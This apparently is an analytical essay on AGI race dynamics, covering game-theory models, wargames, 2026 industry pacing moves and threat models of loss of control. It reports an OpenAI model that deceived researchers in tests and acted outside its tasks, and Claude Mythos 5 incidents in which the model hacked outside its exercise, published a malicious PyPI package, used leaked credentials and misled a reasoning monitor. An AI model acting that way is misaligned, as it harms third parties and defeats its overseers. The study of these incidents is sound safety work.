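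To see how this can be rational, suppose that safe AGI is worth 50 to the winner and nothing to anyone else. A catastrophe costs every company 100, and its probability is 40 per cent. The winner can expect

0.6 × 50 − 0.4 × 100 = −10,

and each loser can expect −40. All of them would prefer that nobody built AGI, which would be worth 0. But a company that drops out while the others continue is certain to be a loser, so it stays in and hopes to lose only 10. Dziuda gives this explanation in an article by UChicago Harris (2026), the University of Chicago's public policy school. Bueno de Mesquita adds that it could explain why companies ask for regulation while investing billions in AI. A rule that slowed everyone down would free them from a race they don't want.

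The critical market size also affects what a government should do about computing power. More resources for each company always bring AGI sooner. When there are few companies, the extra resources can also make AGI safer, because a company under less pressure spends part of them on safety. When there are many companies, the extra resources make AGI more dangerous. Limiting computing power could therefore make AGI more dangerous in a market with few companies.

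*Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk* applies similar reasoning to the moment when a state decides whether to deploy AGI. Let V be the value of AGI, π the chance that it is safe, D the cost of a catastrophe, I the cost of deployment and S the follower's share of the prize. The payoffs are

leader: (1 − S)πV − (1 − π)D − I

follower: SπV − (1 − π)D.

The expected cost of catastrophe, (1 − π)D, appears in both lines and cancels out (the cancellation effect), so a state prefers to lead whenever

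V > I / ((1 − 2S)π).

But leading is only worth more than zero if

V > (I + (1 − π)D) / ((1 − S)π).

The "suicide region" is the range between these two values of V, where a state deploys AGI even though it expects to lose by doing so. A worse catastrophe (a larger D) doesn't deter any state. It widens the region, so there are more cases in which states deploy AGI and expect to lose.

The size of the region depends on S, what the follower gets. The paper assumes that S is close to zero because AGI would let the winner dominate its rival in every domain. With the figures from the last example (V = 50, D = 100, π = 0.6) and a deployment cost of 6, the leader expects −16 and the follower −40 if S is zero, so each side hurries to deploy first. If the follower instead gets 45 per cent of the prize, and the catastrophe is just as likely and just as bad, the leader expects −29.5 and the follower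 −26.5, so neither side wants to go first.

A state that thinks it is more careful than its rival has another reason to hurry, which the paper calls the saviour premium. The premium equals D times the difference between the two sides' chances of deploying a safe AGI. In the example with S at zero, a state that considered its own AGI just 6 percentage points safer than its rival's would be willing to deploy it first even if AGI were worth nothing. The people who fear a catastrophe most may therefore race hardest. Both sides can believe they are the more careful one, even though at least one of them must be wrong.

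### Could companies slow down together?

*Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk* compares deploying AGI now with letting the rival deploy it now, and leaves out the possibility that the rival will also wait. In *Cooperating against Catastrophe*, Fudenberg and Koh (2026) model two companies that can watch each other and change speed at any time. Safety research advances at a steady pace, g, which is slower than the companies' top speed of 1. A disaster would end both companies' profits, but it can happen only when the leading AI is ahead of safety research.

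A company's profits grow at rate α as its own AI improves and shrink at rate β as its rival's does. If the chance of disaster per unit of time is a constant λ whenever AI is ahead of safety, the outcomes are:

- **λ below (1 − g)(α − β):** the companies race, and no equilibrium keeps them at the pace of safety research.
- **λ between (1 − g)(α − β) and (1 − g)α:** racing and pacing are both equilibria.
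- **λ above (1 − g)α:** pacing is an equilibrium and racing is not.

Greater danger does restrain companies in this model. A company that slows down can change what its rival does, so the danger no longer cancels out. *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment* (2026) finds the same three ranges in a simpler game, where the unsafe developer bears the risk itself.

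Fudenberg and Koh's formulas also imply, surprisingly, that restraint can still be possible when companies believe the winner takes all. Suppose that α is 2, g is 0.5 and λ is 0.3. If β is 1, the lower cutoff is 0.5 and the companies can only race. If β is 1.8, so that each company's progress does much more damage to the other, the cutoff falls to 0.1 and pacing becomes possible. When both companies advance together, each one's progress cancels most of what the other gains, so they give up little by slowing down together.

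Pacing works only if each company can see what the other is doing. Fudenberg and Koh find that it is harder to sustain when companies keep new models secret for a while before deploying them, because a company that cheats can build up a lead before its rival reacts. If the danger is in the middle range, a long enough delay can make pacing break down entirely. The leading laboratories have stronger models than the ones they sell, so outside evaluators who reported on the unreleased models could make an agreement easier to keep. Armstrong and colleagues reach a different conclusion, using a model in which teams choose their precautions once and cannot react to each other.

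### How much of the hurry comes from the prize?

Even apart from any desire to win, a company may race because it bears only part of the danger it creates. In *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI*, Gan (2026) tries to separate these two causes. In the paper, three laboratories choose how much of their computing power to use for making AI more capable. Gan focuses on the period from when AI can automate the engineering of AI systems until it surpasses the best human scientists in every field.

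Gan asks how much a month's delay would have to reduce the danger before a laboratory accepted it. (He measures danger as cumulative hazard, the monthly risks added together.) Laboratories acting together would accept a month's delay if it lowered the hazard by r, the monthly discount rate, which is 0.25 percentage points. A laboratory acting alone would accept it only if a month's delay by everyone would lower the hazard by

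Nr + κ(N − 1)P.

N is the number of laboratories, κ measures how much a head start improves the chance of winning, and P is the prize's share of the industry's total value. Laboratories acting together would require r, which is 0.25 points. With three laboratories, Nr is 0.75 points, because a laboratory that slows down alone removes only its own third of the danger. With κ at 0.075 and P at one half, the contest for the prize adds 7.5 points. The total is 8.25 points, about 33 times r.

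| Situation | Length of the period | Risk of catastrophe |
|---|---|---|
| Three laboratories race | 18 months | 75% |
| A head start matters twice as much | 15 months | 81% |
| A head start matters half as much | 29 months | 49% |
| A head start does not matter | 55 months | 12% |
| One rule sets the same pace for everyone | 69 months | 6% |

The risk also rises with the size of the prize. It is 49 per cent if the prize makes up a quarter of the industry's value, 75 per cent if it makes up half, and 81 per cent if it makes up three quarters.

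In the table, removing the contest for the prize eliminates 91 per cent of the extra risk that racing causes, but this figure depends on the order of the calculation. If Gan first makes each laboratory account fully for the danger of its own research, removing the contest eliminates only 39 per cent of the extra risk. The two figures average 65 per cent. The average falls to 44 per cent if the risk of catastrophe at full speed is 25 per cent instead of 75.

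Gan also calculates that if one laboratory alone slowed to the pace that the common rule would set, the other two would reduce the share of their computing power that they spend on making AI more capable from 50 to 35 per cent. The risk would fall from 75 to 57 per cent, about a quarter of the reduction that the rule would bring. Bueno de Mesquita and colleagues likewise expect competitors to slow down in response to a credible promise of caution. In Gan's model, however, competitors might not respond to a small slowdown, and if the prize were small enough they would speed up.

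The White House Accord on Super Intelligence, which six AI and chip companies signed in September 2026, commits them to safety controls and audits but sets no limit on speed, so Gan expects the incentive to race to remain as strong as before. If audits led every laboratory to spend 25 per cent of its computing power on safety instead of 5 per cent, the risk would fall only from 75 to 54 per cent, because the laboratories would offset part of the extra safety by racing faster.

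According to Gan, laboratories that published every discovery immediately would slow down to the pace set by the common rule, because nobody could get ahead and each laboratory's research would speed up all the others. This does not contradict Armstrong and colleagues' warning about information, because the teams they describe learn how capable their rivals are but cannot use what those rivals know. In practice, a laboratory would have to publish everything immediately, and foreign competitors would read the results too.

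### Where the winner's advantage comes from

These models describe what competitors do if they believe that winning is worth a certain amount. The modellers either chose that amount or left it unspecified.

| Model | Stand-in for the winner's advantage | How its value is set |
|---|---|---|
| Armstrong and colleagues | Enmity, e | Varied between 0 and 1 |
| Emery and colleagues | Enmity and decisiveness, m | Varied |
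| Abraham and colleagues | A − B | Left open |
| *Are we Doomed to an AI Race?* | W | Set at 1 or 0.7 |
| Bueno de Mesquita and colleagues | Value of being first | Assumed to be very large |
| *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk* | Follower's share, S | Assumed to be about zero |
| Fudenberg and Koh | Damage from a rival's progress, β | Left open, but below α |
| Gan | Prize share, P, and effect of a head start, κ | P assumed, κ fitted |

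Gan's model comes closest to measuring the advantage, but only indirectly. He assumes that racing laboratories would devote half of their computing power to making AI more capable, then calculates how much a head start must matter to them to justify that choice. If laboratories devoted that much out of habit, or because their investors expected it, the calculation would still indicate that a head start mattered greatly to them.

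It would therefore be circular to cite any of these results as evidence that the winner of the race to AGI will take everything. The evidence has to come from how fast a lead grows, how much of it leaks to rivals, and whether it turns into wealth or military power. Much of that evidence points to a smaller advantage than the one assumed in the most extreme models.

A false belief can still start a race. Suppose that in the example with C at 1.2, the true value of W is 0.7 but both states believe it is 1. Both will race, and each can expect 0.37. That is over 40 per cent less than the 0.65 each could have expected if they had known the truth, trusted each other and paused.

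Both states will race even if only one of them wrongly believes that the winner takes all. A state that believes W is 1 will race whatever its rival does. The rival may know that W is 0.7, but against a racing state it can expect 0.37 from racing and only 0.24 from pausing, so it will race too. It would gain more from convincing the first state that the loser will keep 30 per cent of the prize than from any promise about its own behaviour, because a state that believes in winner-take-all would race even against a rival it trusted completely.

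## How have players and real decision-makers treated their rivals?

In theory, a false belief that the winner takes all is enough to start a race. Some evidence on whether people behave this way comes from games in which players race to build AI, and some comes from companies and governments that are racing now.

### Forty-three games of Intelligence Rising

Intelligence Rising is a role-playing game about the race to advanced AI. *Strategic Insights from Simulation Gaming of AI Race Dynamics* (Gruetzemacher, Avin and colleagues, 2024) describes 43 games, almost 200 hours of play, that three co-authors ran between September 2020 and July 2024.

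Two teams play states, typically the United States and China, and two play technology companies. Each turn, every team chooses two policy actions, which can be anything the players think of, and divides its research effort among projects. Teams choose before learning what the others have done, and they can hide some of their choices. A facilitator then decides what happens, considering each team's budget and its soft, hard and cyber power. The most advanced technology in the game is "radically transformative AI", which includes AGI. A team that builds it rolls dice to see whether it is safe.

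Most games had 8 to 12 players. Players included students and staff of AI companies, insurers and think tanks. In at least 39 games, some players worked in AI development or governance or were training to do so.

Players paid close attention to their rivals, hacking one another's research and signing agreements that they secretly broke. Companies usually sided with their own governments, and the losing side often used military force to stop the winner from deploying its AI. More than one team often built the most advanced AI on the last turn, which Gruetzemacher and colleagues call "winners take all rather than winner takes all". This made a good ending less likely, because each winner rolled separately for safety and one unsafe system was enough to prevent it. If each system had an 80 per cent chance of being safe, for example, the chance of a good ending would be 80 per cent with one winner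 but only 51 per cent with three.

These shared victories are weak evidence that real leads will be short, because the game's designers partly decided how far ideas would spread. The victories often followed a research breakthrough that had become public, sometimes because the facilitator had introduced it as an independent discovery. The designers also built the game so that companies would outpace governments that did not act early, so their observation that governments were usually too slow partly reflects that choice.

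The same three people helped design the game, judged the players' moves and drew the lessons. They drew those lessons partly from memory, because facilitators had filled in a report form for only 17 of the 43 games. The three acknowledge that they pushed the stories in particular directions. Five games took place at conferences of the effective altruism movement, where many people already worry about AI. The game also ends soon after someone builds the most advanced AI, so it provides no evidence about how the owner would treat its rivals in the following years.

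Running the games made the facilitators more worried that a race could lead to a direct military conflict. They also became more willing to accept a Chinese victory, especially if an agreement protected the autonomy of Western states. Such an agreement would let the loser keep more, which also makes restraint easier in several of the formal models.

### RAND's "Day After AGI" exercises

In *Infinite Potential*, Predd, Chessen and Smith (2025) report on six runs of Two Moonshots, a RAND scenario in which participants advise the American president. The participants first learn from intelligence reports that the Chinese Communist Party plans to spend $200 billion to reach AGI within 12 months. Then a leading American company asks for government support because its AI has passed a threshold that the company says is AGI.

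The participants' advice depended on how much they thought being first mattered. Those who expected AGI to give a first-mover advantage wanted a more aggressive response, which would have required the government to bypass its usual procedures. Those more worried about safety were willing to give up some of the American advantage to reach an understanding with China. Participants also wanted the government to be able to find out quickly whether a first-mover advantage would last.

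This fits the theory that people race harder when they believe the prize is large, but doesn't prove it. The participants already had their beliefs, and someone who distrusted China might both expect a large first-mover advantage and prefer aggressive policies. A better test would be to tell a random half of the groups that the advantage would last and the other half that it would not. The Chinese programme was also scripted, so the participants never faced a Chinese team that could respond to their choices.

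*Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment* is a more controlled study, and its title is its main finding. If the finding applies to real laboratories, a leader has reason to worry about a follower's carelessness as well as its speed. But an idealised race leaves out most of what real companies consider, including customers, regulators and their own reputations.

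RAND has also published reports on a simulated robot insurgency, run four times (Smith, Boudreaux and colleagues, 2025, *Infinite Potential*), and a simulated pandemic caused by an AI-generated virus, run ten times with 119 participants (Shenk, Chessen and colleagues, 2026, *Infinite Potential*). These three reports cover only 20 of the hundreds of simulations that RAND's Center for the Geopolitics of AGI has held. Rich Girven, who worked on the pandemic exercises, writes that the goal is "not prediction but preparedness". Officials can use the exercises to learn which decisions they might face and what information they would lack, but not to estimate how often a real government would choose each option.

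### Anthropic's six-week delay

In July 2026, 1,386 people inside AI companies signed *Pacing the Frontier* (2026), a statement that describes "intense competitive pressure" on every company and country not to slow down AI development alone. They asked the US government to support an international effort to develop ways of controlling the pace for everyone.

When Amodei called for a slowdown in September, the heads of OpenAI, xAI and Google DeepMind publicly agreed by the end of the day, according to *‘All Together Now’ in AI. Anthropic, OpenAI & Elon’s ‘Blip 3.0’* (Parekh, 2026). Jensen Huang, the head of Nvidia, had spoken against the idea two days earlier. A company can easily say that everyone should slow down, so what the companies did next is better evidence than their statements.

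On 30 November, Anthropic announced that it was delaying the pretraining of its next model by at least six weeks, from November to January, to improve its security and the model's alignment. Pretraining is the long first stage in which a model learns from a huge body of data. No incident prompted the delay. Anthropic also moved more than 100 technical employees from making models more capable to working on safety (Rojas, 2026, *Anthropic delays next frontier Claude model pretraining to January*).

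*Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks* (StanislavKrym, 2026) quotes Amodei calling the six-week delay "very substantial" because leading American companies are rarely more than a few months apart. He adds that they are rarely more than 6 to 12 months ahead of Chinese models. His comparison of the delay with Anthropic's lead implies that the company considers its rivals relevant.

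The AI Futures Project thinks the delay will have little effect on when dangerous AI arrives. *Reacting to Dario's "We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2"* (Lifland, 2026) includes a table of the median results from the project's model. The table also covers a waiting period, during which a company could not use a new AI model to improve the next one. Anthropic will try a 14-day wait as an experiment, and Amodei wants legislation to require perhaps 60 to 90 days at first.

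| Measure | Effect in the model |
|---|---|
| Six-week pretraining delay | Dangerous capabilities arrive 2 to 3 days later |
| 14-day wait for each new model | Full automation of AI research arrives about 2 weeks later, and automation of nearly all white-collar work about 4 weeks later |
| 60- to 90-day wait for each new model | The same milestones arrive about 2 months and 3.5 to 5 months later |

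Lifland thinks the model slightly underestimates the effect of the pretraining delay, and the other figures are very uncertain. The waiting periods have a larger effect because they delay every new AI model, and those delays add up.

The figure of two to three days is small mainly because Anthropic's other research continues while pretraining waits, so it doesn't measure how much rivals matter. It does suggest that Anthropic gave up much less than six weeks of its research lead. Customers may still have to wait closer to six weeks longer for the next model, so Anthropic could lose sales.

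Rivals would matter much more if Anthropic stopped all its research. Suppose that the leader stops for a time d, and that a follower a time L behind continues at the same speed as before. The date on which anyone first builds dangerous AI then moves back by

min(d, L).

If the follower is three months behind, a six-week stop by the leader delays dangerous AI by six weeks, but a one-year stop delays it by only three months, because the follower builds it first. A follower that relies on copying the leader would take somewhat longer.

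Lifland uses the same reasoning to argue for an agreement with China. He thinks making the risks very small would take many years of slower progress, far longer than the American lead. He wants the United States to pause AI research as soon as possible to show China that it is serious, then try very hard to negotiate. If that failed and China seemed determined to race, he thinks the United States should resume research but go as slowly as it could without losing. Amodei considers a pause "both infeasible and undesirable", partly because he doesn't want authoritarian states to build advanced AI first.

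The mathematician Olle Häggström thinks the danger calls for a complete stop. In *Dario Amodei quantifies how much Anthropic is willing to pace the frontier* (2026), he compares the industry to a car doing 90 kilometres an hour in thick fog near the Grand Canyon. He first described Amodei's plan as slowing to 50, but changed this to 85 after reading about the 14-day wait. Even if six more generations of models each had to wait 14 days, the waits would total only 12 weeks.

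### OpenAI's cancelled model and proposed limits

OpenAI also gave up a chance to move faster. In September it decided not to release GPT-6.1 Astra because the model didn't quite meet its safety bar, according to Ray (2026), in *OpenAI Shelves Newest AI Model After It 'Didn’t Quite Meet the Bar'*. OpenAI had planned to launch it in October, according to a Wall Street Journal report cited by Gangwar (2026), in *OpenAI cancels GPT-6.1 Astra because it lied, cheated, and accessed apps*. The model was supposed to be much better at working without human help, but in tests it tried to deceive researchers and did things outside its assigned tasks.

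OpenAI cancelled the launch even though this left it with one less product to sell while it was competing closely with Anthropic. But a company could also lose customers if its model deceived them, so fear of losing to rivals may have been a reason to cancel as well as a reason to launch. OpenAI continued its research and released GPT-6.2 Astra in November.

OpenAI proposed its own approach to pacing on the day Amodei published his second essay, and Mowshowitz (2026) discusses both in *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*. *OpenAI wants limits on how much smarter than people AI can get* (The Next Web, November 2026) reports that Sam Altman and Greg Brockman suggested that laboratories agree on limits to how far AI may exceed human ability. A laboratory would have to demonstrate adequate safeguards before it passed each limit.

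They suggested measuring progress by perplexity, a measure of how well a model predicts text (lower is better). A model that typically gives the correct next word a probability of one in eight has a perplexity of 8, while one that typically gives it one in four has a perplexity of 4.

Anthropic's Jared Kaplan replied on 4 December in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*. He published Anthropic's perplexity figures and offered to work with OpenAI, but argued that the measure misses much of what makes a model capable and is easy to game. He also expects it to push laboratories towards reinforcement learning, in which a model practises tasks and learns from its successes. Such training could make a model much better at hacking or research without making it better at predicting text.

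Both companies want limits that also bind their competitors, which suggests they think their competitors can affect the outcome. The disagreement over perplexity shows how hard such limits would be to write. If a rival can meet the agreed measure and still improve its AI, each company has to keep watching the others for progress the measure misses.

### "Not a safe AI company"

Some critics think Anthropic's warnings do not match its behaviour. The Next Web's *Nobel and Turing winners sign statement calling Anthropic unsafe before IPO* (November 2026) reports on a statement organised by the Center for AI Safety. The signatories call Anthropic "not a safe AI company" and object that it warns against self-improving AI while racing to build it first. The organisers also criticise Anthropic's February 2026 decision to drop its unilateral commitments to pause.

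Amodei (2026), in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, published twelve days later, defends the company's strategy in general terms. He says that Anthropic's "Race to the Top" means showing that responsible practices are possible and giving competitors reasons to adopt them, rather than building safe AI before others can build unsafe AI. When new employees chose Anthropic because of one of these practices, he tells them to say so to the companies they turned down. He says those companies then become much more interested in the practice.

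Amodei concedes that this strategy works best for the leading company, and that being ahead also speeds up the whole field. He adds that Anthropic has often given up revenue or a substantial part of its commercial lead to act on its principles. This answers the charge that the company never makes sacrifices, but it doesn't show whether Anthropic's example slows the race more than its competition speeds it up. Finding out would require estimating how fast the other companies would have moved without Anthropic.

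Amodei treats rivals as companies he can influence, while the critics worry about how those rivals will respond to Anthropic's progress. Both assume that one company's actions change what the others do.

### Washington and Beijing

The United States and China began to discuss AI risks in autumn 2026 while continuing to compete. After a summit in September, the United States announced a dialogue on AI and a channel for reporting incidents, according to Axios's *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions* (September 2026). Amodei welcomes the channel, which he describes as a hotline, but wants the United States to keep its export controls.

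Trump and Xi Jinping discussed AI again in Shenzhen in November. Catherine Thorbecke writes in *The AI arms race has a new front* (December 2026) that Trump said they had agreed that some "joint guardrails" were needed but gave no details. The Chinese account called for keeping AI "always under human control". US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said the leaders had also agreed that humans must always take part in military decisions made with AI, but Voice of America found no such agreement in the written statements released after the talks.

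So far, these talks have produced a way to communicate but no known limit on either country's AI development. In the same month, the United States tightened its restrictions on Chinese companies' use of chips abroad. A government could adopt both policies for the same reason, since a hotline and an export control are each useful only if the rival's actions can matter.

RAND has proposed an American strategy, called "Freedom of Action", for a future in which nobody knows whether one country could dominate. According to the summary in *Import AI 473* (Clark, 2026), the United States would spend money now to keep its options open. It would invest in AI safety, learn to monitor advanced AI at home and abroad, develop technology to verify agreements, reform its security institutions and prepare emergency plans. RAND also describes seven more specific strategies the country might follow.

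| Strategy | What the United States would do |
|---|---|
| Dominance | Lead AI development and suppress other countries' efforts |
| Co-Development | Build safe superintelligence with a group of countries that includes China |
| Preparedness | Coordinate informally, with voluntary commitments and incident reports |
| Moratorium | Seek a worldwide halt above set thresholds, with verification |
| Deterrence | Halt its own most advanced work and prevent or destroy foreign programmes |
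| Continuity of Society | Build protected settlements in case every other strategy fails |
| Acceleration | Rely on markets and competition to make AI safe |

Dominance is the strategy closest to the idea that the owner of AGI could ignore everyone else, but it still requires the United States to keep suppressing its rivals. RAND lists whether a decisive strategic advantage (DSA) is possible as one of five major uncertainties. If a DSA is possible and the United States could keep it, acting alone may be sensible. If AI spreads too easily, no country could dictate terms to the rest. The other uncertainties are how close the danger is, whether people and AI can coexist, whether countries can cooperate on restraint, and whether technology controls can suppress an AI programme.

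Clark, a co-founder of Anthropic, thinks current American policy mostly resembles Acceleration. He compares it to spending everything on a faster car engine and nothing on seatbelts or brakes.

### Why present conduct is weak evidence

All leading companies and governments are acting as though their rivals matter. But this is weak evidence about whether an owner of AGI could ignore rivals later, because rivals matter before AGI regardless of whether the winner will take everything or face a long contest.

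A calculation with invented numbers shows how little their behaviour should change anyone's mind. Suppose you think there is a 30 per cent chance that the owner of AGI will be able to ignore its rivals. You expect leaders to watch their rivals closely before AGI with a probability of 95 per cent if this is true and 90 per cent if it is false. After seeing that they do, your estimate should rise only to

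0.3 × 0.95 / (0.3 × 0.95 + 0.7 × 0.9) ≈ 0.31.

The people making these decisions may not be the ones who control AGI. Governments took control of companies or formed partnerships with them in a large minority of the Intelligence Rising games, and a real government might do the same once it understood what a company had built. Decision-makers also make public statements partly to influence investors, voters and competitors. A company that calls for shared limits may fear the technology, but it may also want its rivals to slow down.

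Seeing how a company behaved as its lead grew would be more informative. If it lost interest in shared limits after pulling far ahead, that would suggest its leaders no longer thought they needed their rivals' cooperation. They could still be wrong, as the United States discovered when its atomic monopoly did not prevent the Berlin blockade.

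## Would winning settle the outcome?

Suppose one company or state reaches AGI first, with a lead too large for anyone to close in time. It presumably wanted something from winning, such as safety, wealth or a world run on its own principles, and competitors are only one possible obstacle to getting it. In *Thoughts on AGI and world government*, MacAskill and Hadshar (2026) list several things that might follow the first AGI. Competitors might soon catch up and not much would change, or misaligned AI might take over.

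### Owning a system without controlling it

A developer controls an AI system if the developer can decide what the system does, notice when it does something else, and stop it. Owning the model's weights and the data centre doesn't guarantee any of these abilities, and a developer that can't direct its AGI has not won. Rendall and colleagues write that superintelligence could let one state rule over all the others, but that if the AI escapes human control, "it might itself become the hierarch".

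The best evidence about present systems comes from Anthropic, which failed to control some of its own models. *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents*, which Anthropic published in September 2026, covers four cases in which Claude models broke into other organisations' computers. The models were doing hacking exercises in which they had to find a secret piece of information on a target machine. Their instructions said they had no internet access, but a configuration error had left them connected.

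In the most serious case, Claude Mythos 5 uploaded a malicious package to PyPI, the public repository that supplies most Python software. It needed an email address to open an account, so it tried to find cryptocurrency to pay for a phone number, then found a free email service that PyPI had not blocked. Fifteen systems installed the package. One of them leaked login details, which the model used to enter a security company's database.

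Mythos 5 kept writing in its reasoning that it was in a simulation. Anthropic checked whether this explained the model's behaviour by rerunning it from various points with altered evidence. When the evidence that the internet was real was clearer, the model acknowledged possible harm more often but kept attacking. It stopped only when the evidence was unambiguous. Copies of the model that saw the same evidence without the earlier history were much more likely to conclude that the systems were real. Anthropic calls the two faults biased reasoning and recklessness.

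The company had also misunderstood its own models. In July it had described the incidents as closer to operational failures, because it believed the models' statements about a simulation. Its tests before release had not revealed misalignment this severe. One incident happened in January, but Anthropic found it only in August. A monitor Anthropic later built to read models' reasoning would have missed the Mythos 5 incident, because the reasoning persuaded the monitor too. Anthropic's new live monitors, however, reliably caught this kind of behaviour.

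None of these incidents is evidence that the models wanted power. Each involved a single copy working on its assigned task with the usual cyber safeguards off, and Anthropic found no attempt to hide anything. A separate test by AISI looks worse in one respect, because Mythos 5 created fake accounts to pressure the maintainer of a real software project. AISI first reported that incident on 4 August, and Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) also mentions it.

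In a simulated version of the PyPI case, the newer models Claude Opus 5 and Claude Mythos 5.1 took severely harmful actions about 30 per cent of the time, compared with about 80 per cent for Mythos 5. The test was designed to provoke such behaviour, so these rates can't be used to predict how often an AGI would disobey. But the incidents show that a leading developer can be wrong about what its system will do and take months to find out.

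An AGI could ruin its owner's plans even if it had no goals of its own. If a state told its AI to rehearse an attack on a simulated copy of a rival's missile command, and a configuration error connected the AI to the real system, the rival would have no way of knowing that the attack was a mistake.

### The Manhattan Trap

*The Manhattan Trap* (Katzke and Futerman, 2024) accepts the main premises of the case for racing, which are that superintelligence would give its first owner a decisive military advantage, and that governments know this and act mainly to survive. It argues that these same premises make a race extremely dangerous, because the winner would have to get past three barriers.

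The first is war, since rivals would have good reason to attack the project before it was finished. Katzke and Futerman think a leader could avoid a serious risk of attack in only three ways. Its rivals might not understand what superintelligence could do, but then the leader would have no need to race them. The leader might keep the project secret, which is unlikely for something so large. Or its rivals might expect to win, which means the race is close and the leader has no time to spare for safety. Better security doesn't remove the problem, because rivals that can't steal the leader's work have more reason to use force.

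The second barrier is keeping control of the AI. An AI that could defeat every foreign army could also defeat its owner's army, so the same power that makes it such a large prize would make losing control of it equally damaging. Katzke and Futerman also expect loss of control to be more likely if AI gives such an advantage, because the advantage would probably require very fast progress, which leaves little time for safety work. They take no position on how likely loss of control is.

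The third barrier is inside the winning country. Whoever commands an AI that can overpower other states can probably overpower courts and legislatures too. If the United States raced to protect democracy from an authoritarian China and won, whoever controlled the AI could still end democracy at home.

Katzke and Futerman use simple numbers to explain why a state might still race. Suppose the United States is about to build superintelligence and sees a 10 per cent chance of losing control of it. If it holds back, it sees a 20 per cent chance that China will build superintelligence, which it considers as bad as losing control. It should then go ahead, because going ahead gives it a 90 per cent chance of avoiding the worst outcome, while holding back gives it 80 per cent.

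This calculation leaves out the other two barriers. If war and a seizure of power at home each had a 10 per cent chance of defeating the purpose of the project, the chance of success would fall to

0.9 × 0.9 × 0.9 ≈ 0.73,

and holding back would be better. But if the chance that China would build superintelligence were 50 per cent instead of 20, going ahead would be better again. The argument therefore depends heavily on whether restraint by one side would restrain the other.

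Katzke and Futerman think it would, because they see the race as a trust dilemma. In their example, each state gets 10 points if both hold back and 1 if both race. If only one races, it gets 2 and the other gets nothing. A state should then hold back if it sees at least a one in nine chance (about 11 per cent) that its rival will do the same. The equal states in *Are we Doomed to an AI Race?* needed to be about 73 per cent sure. The difference comes mostly from Katzke and Futerman's assumption that racing alone is worth a fifth as much as mutual restraint. A government that trusted its engineers and its constitution would value racing alone much more highly.

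### Dangers that remain if the AI obeys

Solving alignment would not make the winner safe from everything else. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum name five ways in which AI could cause a catastrophe, by which they mean at least 100 million deaths or something comparably bad. Alignment by itself removes only the first, a takeover by misaligned AI. The others are:

- A person or group uses an obedient AGI to seize power.
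- A state starts a war to stop its rival from getting AGI.
- A series of smaller disruptions weakens society until it collapses.
- People gradually hand over decisions to AI because those who refuse cannot compete, until humans no longer control their institutions.

These dangers continue after somebody builds AGI. A safe first system could be followed by a more powerful one that is unsafe, or a responsible owner by a reckless one. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum conclude that even a winner that controls its AGI cannot use it however it likes if it wants to avoid a catastrophe that would also hurt the winner. Many of the remedies are laws and agreements, which take time and public debate, and a secret race leaves little room for either. A winner with a very long lead would have more time to work on these remedies afterwards, if it chose to.

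An advocate of racing can reply that a rival's victory would bring the same dangers under a worse government. This is the cancellation effect again, and it depends on the rival building AGI anyway. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum answer that no rival is certain to race, and that a state that races makes its rival more likely to join in. They don't say what a state should do if its rival is certain to race. In 2026, Rendall and colleagues still think that China does not appear bent on racing to superintelligence.

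The advocate's reply is strongest if the leader's project would replace the rival's. If both projects continue, two systems could go wrong, as in the shared victories of Intelligence Rising.

### What a 90 per cent share secures

Even a winner with an obedient AGI might not control everything. Suppose the winner controls 90 per cent of the world's computing power, industry and weapons, and one rival controls the other 10 per cent. Could the rival still change the long-run future by using its share more skilfully?

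Paul Christiano's essay *The strategy-stealing assumption* (2019) gives a reason to think that winning would not settle the outcome. The assumption is that if one group has a strategy for gaining long-run influence, another group of about the same size can use a similar one and gain about as much. Christiano uses "influence" to mean resources that a group can later use however it chooses. He was writing about humans competing with misaligned AI, but the reasoning also applies to two states.

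The argument relies on symmetry. The winner's 90 per cent can be divided into nine blocks, each as large as the rival's share. If the rival finds a clever way to expand, such as mining asteroids, the winner does the same with each of its blocks. Ten equal blocks used in the same way have the same expected result, so the rival ends up with about a tenth of the total and the winner with nine tenths.

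This argument limits what the rival can gain, but the winner still has to notice the rival's strategy, understand it and copy it before the best asteroids are gone. The argument also doesn't guarantee the rival its 10 per cent, because a small state cannot copy a strategy that works only for a large one, such as cutting off trade and outgrowing the rest of the world.

Christiano discusses many ways the assumption could fail. One is that some goals are easier to pursue than others. A developer can measure whether an AI has made money much more easily than whether it has improved people's lives, so a rival that cares only about money may get more out of its AI.

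Humans also need to stay alive and sane. A misaligned AI could release a deadly virus, and its human opponents could not usefully respond with a virus of their own. A very persuasive AI could change what the winner's leaders wanted. Those leaders might have to cut themselves off from much of the world's information to protect their judgement.

People also want to enjoy what they have. Suppose an automated economy doubles every year if it reinvests all its output, and the rival does this while the winner consumes a fifth of its output and grows by 80 per cent a year. If the rival starts with a ninth of the winner's resources, it catches up in about 21 years. The winner could prevent this by consuming less, but the rival would then be influencing how the winner's people lived. Joe Carlsmith develops this worry in his talk *Can goodness compete?*, arguing that even after people have solved technical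 alignment, good values may lose to "locust-like" ones that seek growth and power for their own sake.

### Why a weak rival can still bargain

A rival that can't gain much for itself may still be able to destroy what the winner has. Measure the value of the future in points, with 90 for the winner and 10 for the rival, and suppose that the rival could destroy half of everything. Doing so would cost the rival 5 points and the winner 45. In general, if the rival's share is s, each point it gives up by destroying things costs the winner

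(1 − s) / s

points. The ratio is 9 when the rival has 10 per cent and 99 when it has 1 per cent. A larger share therefore gives the winner more to lose, while a weaker rival has less to lose by carrying out its threat.

If the winner saw a 20 per cent chance that the rival would carry out this threat, its expected loss would be 9 points, so it might give up several points to remove the danger. The rival could then end up with well over its original tenth. Nuclear weapons are the obvious means, but a deadly virus or an attack on the winner's power grid could also work.

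The winner can refuse the rival's demand. The rival would still lose 5 points and gain nothing by carrying out its threat, so it has no reason to make the threat if it knows the winner will never give in. But the winner has to be right about this every time, and a rival that hates the winner, or whose leaders expect to die anyway, may not care about the loss.

A rival may also take risks that would be foolish for the winner. Suppose the rival could deploy an untested technology that has a 30 per cent chance of destroying everything but would otherwise double its share to 20 per cent. The table compares the expected results if the winner copies the strategy, which restores the original shares but adds a second, independent 30 per cent risk.

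| What happens | Winner | Rival |
|---|---|---|
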